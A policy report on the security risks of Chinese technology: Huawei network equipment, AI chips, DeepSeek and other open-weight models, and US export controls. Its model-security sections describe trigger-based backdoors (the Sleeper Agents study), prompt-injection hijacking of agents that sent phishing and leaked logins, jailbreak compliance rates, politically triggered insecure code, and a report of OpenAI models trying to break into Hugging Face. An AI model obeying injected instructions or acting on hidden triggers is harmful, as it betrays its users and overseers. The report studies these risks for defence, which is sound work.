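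Badly written code is a security problem whoever wrote it, because criminals and other countries' spies can exploit it as easily as Chinese spies can. The usual remedies are to demand repairs or buy a better product. In January 2020 the British government compromised by keeping Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and limiting its share of the rest.

Six months later the government ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Its stated reason was that new American sanctions had cut Huawei off from US chip technology, so the company would have to redesign its products with parts that British experts did not expect to be able to vet. The government had not discovered a backdoor. HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that the board had no input into the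 government's decisions about Huawei.

In 2018 Australia advised operators to avoid suppliers likely to receive "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" that conflict with Australian law, as Tom's Hardware's *China Could Force Huawei to Hand Over Data, Say Experts* recounts. This test does not depend on the quality of the supplier's code, because the concern is future leverage. An operator keeps a mobile network for many years, installs the supplier's software updates and often relies on its engineers for repairs. Inspectors who check the software today cannot vet an update that a government might demand during a crisis five years later.

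Deciding without proof of sabotage is reasonable for equipment that is expensive to replace, since proof would come only after the damage had happened. But it leaves Huawei no way to settle the concern, because the company can repair a bug but no inspection can show that the Chinese government will never give it an order. The argument also depends on an estimate of how hostile relations with China may become, and governments can reasonably disagree about that.

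### High-risk suppliers in the European Union

EU governments have moved in the same direction more slowly. In 2020 they agreed on a set of recommended measures, the 5G Security Toolbox, and in January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules in a revision of the Cybersecurity Act (Charalambous and Michael, *The spotlight on suppliers*, 2026). Under the draft, the Commission could designate whole countries as sources of cyber risk, then treat suppliers with ties to those countries as high-risk and exclude them from essential infrastructure. The draft covers 18 sectors, including energy and transport, according to Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026). Mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove a listed supplier's components from key parts of their networks (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026).

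In late November 2026, EU member states reportedly dropped the power to designate countries such as China because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. They kept the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment, so Huawei is still exposed, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026). Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that the EU would lose influence if it refused to name its adversaries. The Parliament must also agree to the final law.

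China had objected to the draft at the World Trade Organization in June, calling "non-technical risks" an arbitrary basis for excluding companies (Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026)). It has a point that the term is vague, and deciding company by company at least requires officials to give reasons for each ban. But for Huawei the reasons would probably be the same, since the main concern is still what the Chinese government could make it do.

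The chief executives of 17 European operators warned that removing the equipment could use up money meant for building 5G and 6G networks and disrupt service, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that EU governments have proposed a more flexible deadline that would take account of the level of risk and the available alternatives. Operators have a commercial interest in delay, but their complaint is also evidence of how hard it is to leave a supplier.

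### Huawei's AI chips and cloud services abroad

An AI data centre can hold more sensitive material than a mobile network does. It can hold a ministry's records, the models the ministry has trained on them and the services that depend on those models. Some Chinese companies rent out computing power from machines they own in cloud regions (groups of data centres in one area). Huawei runs cloud regions in Johannesburg, Riyadh and Cairo, among other places. Chinese companies also sell chips and servers to governments that want to run them themselves.

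Huawei markets its data centres as a route to digital sovereignty. Bagwandeen writes in *Huawei*, an analysis published by Georgetown University, that several African governments are building local data centres to rely less on the United States and Europe for storing data. Storing data at home gives a country's courts and regulators more control over it, but if Huawei's engineers maintain the machines, they may still be able to access it.

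Huawei's largest known offer of AI chips to a foreign government is modest. In August 2026 Bloomberg revealed that Huawei had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government within 12 months (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). Huawei offered 1,408 top-end Ascend 950-series chips for training models and another 600, either the same chips or older 910Bs, for two clusters that would run trained models. Together, the 2,008 chips are roughly as capable as a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors. That is probably enough to adapt existing models and serve them to government offices, but leading AI companies use vastly more computing power to train a new model.

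No export of Huawei's Ascend processors had been confirmed before the Egyptian bid. In 2025 the company offered a couple of thousand to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but completed no deal. It offered only its second-best model because it could not make enough of the best. American restrictions on chipmaking tools have held down its output for years, and every chip it exports leaves one fewer for AI companies in China. For now, low production limits the spread of Chinese AI hardware more than foreign governments' security rules do.

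Even so, Washington took the bid seriously enough that the State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo on 1 September. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026), an article for the American-funded broadcaster Alhurra, reports that Xi and Egypt's president agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI but that the big technology deal went to the American side. Huawei may therefore still be waiting for its first completed sale. Stan argues that such a sale would matter beyond its size because it would show that foreign buyers want the chips and that Huawei can deliver them.

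### Spying, shutdowns and lock-in

A supplier, or a government that controls it, might read a customer's data, cut off the service, or make it too costly for the customer to leave. The public evidence is much stronger for some of these risks than for others.

Spying has happened, most clearly at the AU, though in neither theft is there public proof that the supplier helped. No comparable case has come to light at a Chinese-built AI data centre, of which there are few. The technical risk there is real. A ministry can encrypt stored files and keep the keys, but computers normally have to decrypt data before a model can process it, and whoever administers the machines may be able to copy it at that point. (The data that people type into Chinese chatbots raises a separate problem, because it goes to the provider directly.)

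There is no well-documented case of a Chinese company shutting down a foreign network or data centre on Beijing's orders, so the danger of a cutoff is so far a forecast. The danger also varies with the contract. A cloud provider could suspend an account within minutes, whereas a government that owns its Ascend chips could keep using them and would suffer gradually, as spare parts and security updates ran out. A cutoff is still plausible, since China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States. The EU's retreat on designating countries suggests that Beijing can also get results by threatening trade, without disrupting any network.

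Lock-in is the best documented of these risks. When a power failure knocked out part of the AU's network in June 2020, Chinese technicians quickly repaired it. The former AU official who spoke to Reuters did not expect the organisation to protest about the stolen camera footage, because China was so important in keeping the AU running. "Attacking the Chinese, for us, it's a very bad idea," the official said. One official's opinion is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the AU's year of silence after the first theft and its new agreement with Huawei in 2019.

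Financing adds to the dependence, because a government that borrowed from China to buy a network may still be repaying the loan when it wants to replace the equipment. In AI, software also adds to the dependence. Developers use Huawei's tools to write programs for Ascend chips and Nvidia's tools for Nvidia chips, and moving a large system from one to the other takes skilled work. This is also one reason Huawei finds it hard to win Nvidia's customers.

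### The case against American suppliers

Governments outside the Western alliances often reply that American infrastructure carries the same risks. They have good evidence on spying. New America points out that *Le Monde* also reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the British intelligence agency GCHQ had spied on the AU's communications in 2009 and 2010. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order US cloud companies to hand over data that they store abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies without an individual warrant.

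Lehman's comparison of the two countries' laws is therefore partly right. An important difference is that American companies can fight the government in independent courts, as Apple did in 2016 when it refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The courts offer less protection to a ministry in Cairo than to an American citizen, because surveillance orders are often secret and foreigners have few rights under the American laws.

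The United States has a longer record of withholding technology than China does. The US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court itself.

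The US government also uses loans to influence what others buy. Tanner's *ExIm prepares US$100m loan for Africell to not buy Chinese gear* reported that the US Export-Import Bank was preparing to lend the African operator Africell $100 million to discourage it from buying Huawei or ZTE equipment. TechCentral's *US in move to counter Huawei in Africa* (September 2026) described a broader effort by the Trump administration to counter Huawei's expansion in Africa.

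The comparison affects who has most reason to refuse Chinese equipment, though it does not make that equipment safe. Poland and Japan depend on the United States for their defence and could be on the opposite side from China in a war, so they can sensibly treat Chinese leverage as the greater danger. Egypt has no such alliance and may see China and the United States as two large powers that both spy and use technology to apply pressure. It might do best to divide its systems between suppliers and train its own staff to run them. That costs more than accepting one company's package, but changing suppliers does not remove the need for training. The AU replaced its servers after the first theft, yet three years later its technicians warned in an internal memo that they were "still weak to prevent another attack".

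## DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, an AI model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. People could use it through a free phone app, which soon topped Apple's American download chart, or download the model and run it on their own machines. Governments started restricting DeepSeek within days. They worried mostly about the app, which sends whatever people type to servers in China. A downloaded model can run without contacting DeepSeek, so it poses different risks.

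### The restrictions and their legal grounds

Italy's data protection authority acted first, asking DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so it did not need evidence of spying. DeepSeek later became more cooperative, and in January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed a separate case about invented answers after the company promised clearer warnings.

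South Korea also treated DeepSeek as a privacy problem. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in the country in February 2025, after the Korean privacy commission questioned its handling of data. The commission found that the app had sent users' information, including the text of their prompts, abroad without their consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean stores at the end of April. Several ministries had blocked it on their own computers.

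Taiwan and Australia restricted DeepSeek on national security grounds. Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use it, saying it endangered the country's information security. In February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's apps and web services, under the rules that govern how agencies protect their own systems. Private citizens could still use them.

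The legal ground for a restriction affects how the restriction can end. DeepSeek got back into Korean app stores in about ten weeks by changing its policies, but it has no similar way to settle the security concerns of Taiwan or Australia, just as Huawei had none in Britain.

In the United States, individual agencies and states were the first to restrict DeepSeek. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a state executive order that barred anyone from downloading DeepSeek's AI over a state-run wireless network. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills against using DeepSeek and other Chinese models on state devices. A federal law of December 2025 addressed the use of DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

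The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the ban to civilian agencies in an order issued on 24 July 2026 but not published until October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and remove its products, along with any third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order's legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude risky suppliers from federal purchasing. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the ban also applies to federal contractors and subcontractors.

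An agency that needs DeepSeek for a critical task has 60 days to apply for an exception. If DHS counts from July, the deadline passed on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

Most of DHS's evidence is about DeepSeek's own service. The department cited the servers in China, the personal details users give when they open an account, possible device tracking, and critical vulnerabilities that outside researchers had found in the iPhone app. Its only claim about the models themselves was that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". But the order also covers a product that an American company has built on downloaded weights and runs in Virginia.

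The order seems well founded for the app. For everything built on the weights, it is a precaution with little published evidence to support it, though a government that can easily buy American models gives up little by taking it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that agencies struggle to trace which of their suppliers' products contain DeepSeek's work, so the order will be hard to enforce in full. DeepSeek's models remain widely available to everyone else in the United States.

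### Three ways for a ministry to use the model

A health ministry that wants a model to summarise letters from patients and help its programmers could use DeepSeek's app, rent DeepSeek's model from another company, or run the weights on its own machines.

If an official pastes a patient's letter into the DeepSeek app, the patient's name and illness go to a server in China. DeepSeek may promise confidentiality, but China's National Intelligence Law would oblige it to help the security services if they asked. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters, without offering public evidence, that DeepSeek was already sharing user information with Chinese surveillance agencies. The data certainly goes to China, but it is unclear what happens to it afterwards.

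The ministry could avoid that transfer by renting the model from a cloud provider outside China. Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 within days of its release. The letter would then go to the provider rather than to DeepSeek, and would be subject to the laws of the provider's country. A ministry equally worried about American surveillance might choose a local company instead.

If the ministry runs the weights itself, the letter doesn't have to leave the building. But the full R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, so the ministry needs a server with several expensive chips and staff to maintain it. It also has to handle work that a provider would otherwise do, such as controlling access and keeping the surrounding software secure.

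| Risk | DeepSeek's app | Another company's servers | The ministry's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data transfer | Prompts and account details go to China | Prompts go to the provider | None needed, but an attacker could still steal data |
| Political bias | In the model, plus any filters DeepSeek adds | In the model, plus any filters the provider adds | In the model, unless the ministry retrains it |
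| Insecure or hidden behaviour | DeepSeek can change the model without notice | The provider can test and keep a fixed version | The ministry can test and keep a fixed version |
| Dependence on updates | A cutoff ends the service at once | The old version lasts as long as the provider offers it | The old version keeps working, but new ones may not come |

Running the model outside China addresses the data problem much better than it addresses bias and unwanted behavior, which come with the weights. A ministry can try to remove these through further training, as the American search company Perplexity did in February 2025 when it released a version of R1 that would answer questions the original avoided. The DHS order presumably covers that version too.

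Hidden behaviour is the hardest risk to assess. A weights file is mostly a long list of numbers, so ordinary malware is a fairly small risk if the file format is safe and the software that loads it is trusted. But a developer could train a model to behave badly only when it meets a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

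If a model had a hidden trigger that worked only in a certain year, a ministry that tested it in a different year would not find the trigger. No one has publicly shown that a Chinese company has planted such a trigger, and a developer in any country could use the same technique. Open weights at least let independent researchers test the exact model that people use, which they can't do with a closed model.

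### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The most widely cited tests of DeepSeek come from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results on 19 benchmarks.

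The most important security result for a ministry concerns agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. An attacker can hide instructions in a message so that the agent reads them and obeys them instead of its user. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than those running on leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. An agent could be hijacked even on the ministry's own machines, so keeping the model out of China would not be enough to keep the patients' letters safe.

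CAISI also found that R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This is mainly a danger to others rather than to a government body using the model, such as a health ministry, which is unlikely to make such requests.

To test for political bias, CAISI asked the models questions about Chinese history and politics (190 of them, according to the security news site iHLS). The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. A buyer can't tell from this ratio how often the problem occurs. The bias matters less for patients' letters, few of which will mention Tiananmen Square, than for tutoring history in a school or briefing a foreign ministry.

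The evaluation also found that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average for similar results.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used CAISI's test results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, and President Trump had instructed it in his AI strategy to evaluate Chinese models and look for signs of foreign influence. This is a reason to check whether the tests were fair, though it doesn't mean the results are wrong.

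Critics objected mostly to what CAISI's evaluation left out. Crypto News Navigator's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk* argued that the evaluation ignored newer DeepSeek models, which had cut prices by more than half, and did not mention that users can install the models themselves. Eric Hartford, a developer who adapts open models, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or hidden data transfer.

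Hartford is right that weak resistance to hijacking is not a backdoor, but a buyer still needs to know about the weakness, as with Huawei's badly written code. The complaint about prices was fair, and CAISI's later work supports it.

### Later tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It judged the model about eight months behind the best American ones, but cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 Pro much closer to the frontier. CAISI (2026) explains that it had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, including some non-public ones, which makes it harder for either side to choose flattering tests. CAISI's decision to publish the cost result also suggests that it was not only trying to promote American products.

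Hijacking results have also changed. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked. When an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model is probably more robust than other open-weight models.

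This suggests that the weakness in the older DeepSeek models came more from their engineering than from their country of origin. It also means that a government can't base a policy for "Chinese models" on one company's products from 2025. According to NIST, Z.ai released a successor, GLM-5.3, in August, so even the July tests cover a model that some users will have replaced.

A model's political bias can vary with the language of the question. In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on an expanded set of political questions. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, but with 7 per cent in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A ministry in Cairo or Bogotá would therefore see much less of the bias than one that works in Chinese, at least with this model. CAISI did not report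 results for languages such as Swahili or Urdu.

There is less evidence about the newest models. CAISI's published evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro has no results on political bias or hijacking, and its July 2026 evaluation of Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute covers only cyberattacks. In a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

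Open weights make misuse harder to prevent, whatever country a model comes from. Someone who has the weights can remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. This is a good reason to test powerful models before releasing their weights. But it gives a ministry little reason to avoid Kimi K3, because criminals can download the model whether or not the ministry does.

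American developers have had failures too. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models. Hugging Face fought off the attack, partly with the help of open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A buyer who rejects Chinese models over hidden or unexpected behaviour should ask American suppliers about the same risk.

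### CrowdStrike's study of insecure code

The best evidence that political training can affect unrelated work comes from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company. Its researchers asked R1 to write code and sometimes added irrelevant details about who the code was for. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote seriously vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time without these details, and 27.2 per cent of the time when told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

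The company ran the downloaded weights rather than the app, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference. It paired each of 50 coding tasks with 121 combinations of added words and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

In one example, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group. The site looked complete, with a sign-up form and an admin page, but it never checked who was logging in, so anyone could open the admin page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When they requested a website for a football fan club, the flaws were milder.

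R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost never refused. Sometimes it produced a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer. Because no outside filter was running, these refusals must have come from the weights. A refusal is easier to deal with than insecure code because the programmer notices it.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek intended to produce insecure code. It thinks that training R1 to satisfy China's rule on "core socialist values" may have taught the model negative associations with certain groups, and that these associations then made its other work worse, including its code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike presents this explanation as a guess because it has no access to DeepSeek's training.

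The study has some weaknesses. CrowdStrike makes money when companies worry about security, and it does not name the Western models in its comparison. It used another AI model to judge the code. In a sample of 85 answers that a person also checked, that model classified vulnerable code correctly in 91 per cent of cases. The headline increase of "up to 50%" is relative. Each combination of words produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result means 68 seriously flawed answers, compared with a normal level of about 48.

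The effect is probably real, though modest. A few gaps of that size could occur by chance among 121 combinations, but chance gaps would be unlikely to involve Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong in particular. No comparable test of DeepSeek's 2026 models has appeared.

The finding mainly gives the health ministry a reason to review code the model writes before using it, as it should with any model. A group that works with Tibetans or Uyghurs has a better reason to choose another model. Using a smaller version of R1 does not avoid the problem. CrowdStrike also tested one that DeepSeek had made by training an American model, Meta's Llama, on R1's answers, and it often showed even stronger biases. An office with modest computers is most likely to install one of these smaller versions.

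Models from developers outside China can also be politically biased. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, discusses the CrowdStrike result alongside Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Chinese law, however, requires the bias, so a developer could not legally remove it for users in China. CSIS researchers who studied DeepSeek's answers on foreign policy recommend in *Hawkish AI?* that national security agencies test models continuously on realistic scenarios. A civilian ministry could run a smaller version of these tests with a few hundred of its own documents.

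### How many people use Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly, largely because they are good, cheap and easy to get. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reviewed several Chinese models released in early 2026 and noted that all came with open weights and permissive licences, and that their developers also sold access at a fraction of American prices. An office can therefore adapt such a model and build a product on it without negotiating a contract.

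CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) estimated that Chinese models made up about 17 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American models at about 16 per cent. Those figures are more than a year old, and the Chinese share may well have grown since.

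Downloads vary widely between individual models. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same stage, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time, so capability alone does not explain which models people download.

Download counts are a poor measure of dependence. A cloud provider can serve millions of customers from one downloaded copy. The counts can also overstate use, since a student may download ten models and use none of them, and automated systems often fetch the same files repeatedly. They also exclude people who use models through apps. Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, passed 50 million daily users during the Chinese New Year holiday in 2026.

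To judge its country's exposure, a government would need to know which public services run on Chinese models, whether they run downloaded weights or connect to a service in China, and how long it would take to replace them. Few governments publish this information. DHS's trouble tracing DeepSeek through its own suppliers suggests that even the United States doesn't have a full list.

### Limits on access, from both capitals

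The main danger for users of open-weight models is that later versions will not be available. The reported talks between Chinese agencies and AI companies about foreign downloads are one sign that this could happen. Another is that companies have begun to release weights some time after a model's launch. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. An eleven-day delay does little harm, but it shows that the company decides separately for each model whether to release the weights.

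On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

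The exemption should reassure people who already have the weights. It is less reassuring about future models, because officials can delay or refuse even a simplified licence. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, adds in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

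The draft would also apply to companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners who use them through a website, app or API. If Beijing tightened the rules, foreign customers might find it easiest to use Chinese models in the way that sends their data to China, which would worsen the data problem. The possibility of tighter rules also gives a ministry a reason to download and store any model it relies on while it can.

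The United States has used similar powers. In 2026 it restricted foreign access to models made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Anthropic had announced in September 2025 that it would stop serving mostly Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based. Anthropic does not release its models' weights, so a foreign customer who loses access has no copy to keep using. A Chinese open-weight model is safer in this respect than an American closed one, even for a buyer who trusts the US government more than China's.

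That advantage has limits, because a stored model slowly becomes outdated, and if researchers find a new way to hijack it, the ministry may have to build its own defences. But replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing a mobile network. The software that runs open-weight models generally supports many of them, including American ones such as gpt-oss, so an office can often change models after some testing and adjustment. Switching takes more work if the office has retrained a model on its own records or built many services around the way it behaves.

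A government can keep this risk small without banning Chinese models by storing the weights, avoiding features that only one supplier offers, and testing a replacement every year or so. The same preparation would help if an American supplier withdrew.

### The dispute over distillation

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of building their models partly by copying, through a technique called distillation. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. DeepSeek openly used distillation to make the smaller versions of R1. The dispute is about companies that use it on a competitor's model without permission.

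In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP charged in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek appeared to have used stolen American technology. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The DHS order does not mention this advisory, so the ban on DeepSeek is not based on it.

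According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with American officials in July. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing products. If the accusation is true, the Chinese companies probably broke the terms they had agreed to. American officials and people familiar with the Chinese developers disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains.

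A company that ignored one contract might ignore another, so the charge gives some reason to doubt the company's promises about the data that users type into its app. It would be more serious if the Chinese government knew, because that would suggest that officials tolerate such conduct when it helps China's industry. Still, saying that the government was "likely" aware is a weaker claim than saying that it directed the conduct, and the agencies have an interest in protecting American companies.

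The charge of copying has much less bearing on whether the weights are safe to run. Learning from Claude's answers does not cause a model to send data to China. However, copying may carry over a model's skills without the safety work behind them, which would give a ministry another reason to test the finished model itself.

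## Export controls in China's governance texts

Chinese developers who learn from American models still need powerful chips to train and run their own models, and since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep the best chips from them. The Chinese government wants these export controls lifted, and critics suspect that its AI governance texts are largely a way to achieve this. Chinese diplomats do use the texts to argue against the controls. But in September 2026 China agreed to safety talks with the United States that left the controls off the agenda, and it continued the talks after the US tightened them in November.

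### What the United States restricts

The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip that was very fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. They also restricted chipmaking tools and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon had versions for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly.

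On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department closed that gap. It dropped the condition about data exchange and relied mainly on a score:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. Some chips scoring between 2,400 and 4,800 also needed a licence, depending on their performance per square millimetre. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the lower threshold.

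The United States has loosened and tightened the rules several times since. In December 2024 officials added the fast memory that AI chips depend on to the controls. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in January 2026 began to consider licences for the H200, a much stronger chip. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese buyers had ordered few because China was trying to build its own.

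### The wording from 2023 to 2026

In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* of 2023, the Chinese government opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". At the UN, China and many developing countries use "unilateral coercive measures" to mean sanctions that the Security Council has not approved. The initiative doesn't name the United States, but in October 2023 no other country was restricting AI chips on a comparable scale. The passage is two sentences long, and most of the document covers other subjects, such as privacy, bias and human control of AI.

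The language became much milder in General Assembly resolution 78/311 of July 2024. China needed wording that the United States would accept, and the resolution dropped the complaints about monopolies and coercive measures but kept the call for a "non-discriminatory business environment". A Chinese diplomat can quote that phrase against chip controls, because a licensing rule that treats a buyer in Shanghai differently from one in Tokyo is discriminatory in the everyday sense. An American diplomat can answer that the phrase is about ordinary commerce and does not cover national security measures.

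The 2025 action plan is also mild. Its passage on joint research calls on countries to lower technological barriers. Premier Li Qiang was blunter in the accompanying speech, naming the short supply of AI chips as a bottleneck and warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping urged countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to the state news agency's report *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). The earlier texts object to barriers, while Xi objected to the reason Washington gives for them. This makes his speech the most direct challenge to the controls among the four texts, although, like the others, it doesn't name the United States.

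### The case that the language is about chips

Chinese officials and state media have themselves linked export controls to AI governance, as Fu Cong did on the day the 2024 resolution passed. In an editorial of 12 November 2026, the state newspaper China Daily accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China.

Reporters read the language the same way. In *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, Ng and Chan (2026) of the Associated Press mention the American-led restrictions alongside Xi's line about national security, which they call a longstanding Chinese complaint. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, says the controls are the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*,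 reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests on a visit to Washington in September.

The critics also need to explain how a non-binding text could weaken a US licensing rule, since a motive alone doesn't make the wording dangerous. The most plausible route is through other governments, because the United States can't enforce its controls alone. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Dutch company ASML, and Japanese companies supply other essential tools. The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own restrictions in 2023 after American pressure. Under the November 2026 rules, enforcement also depends on the countries that host data centres with Chinese customers.

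All these governments have companies that would like to sell to China. If the governments have repeatedly signed statements against discrimination, exclusive groups and broad uses of national security, those companies and Chinese diplomats can quote the statements back to them whenever Washington asks for another restriction. Repeated wording also tends to become the starting point for the next negotiation. On this account, even a non-binding resolution is useful if it makes cooperation with Washington a little more embarrassing each year.

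The language appears to be spreading. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council in September 2026 that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg calls this a thinly veiled criticism of the American chip controls, or possibly of rules that would favour a few top models over open-source ones. Pakistan's support is not very surprising, since it is a founding member of WAICO and one of China's closest partners.

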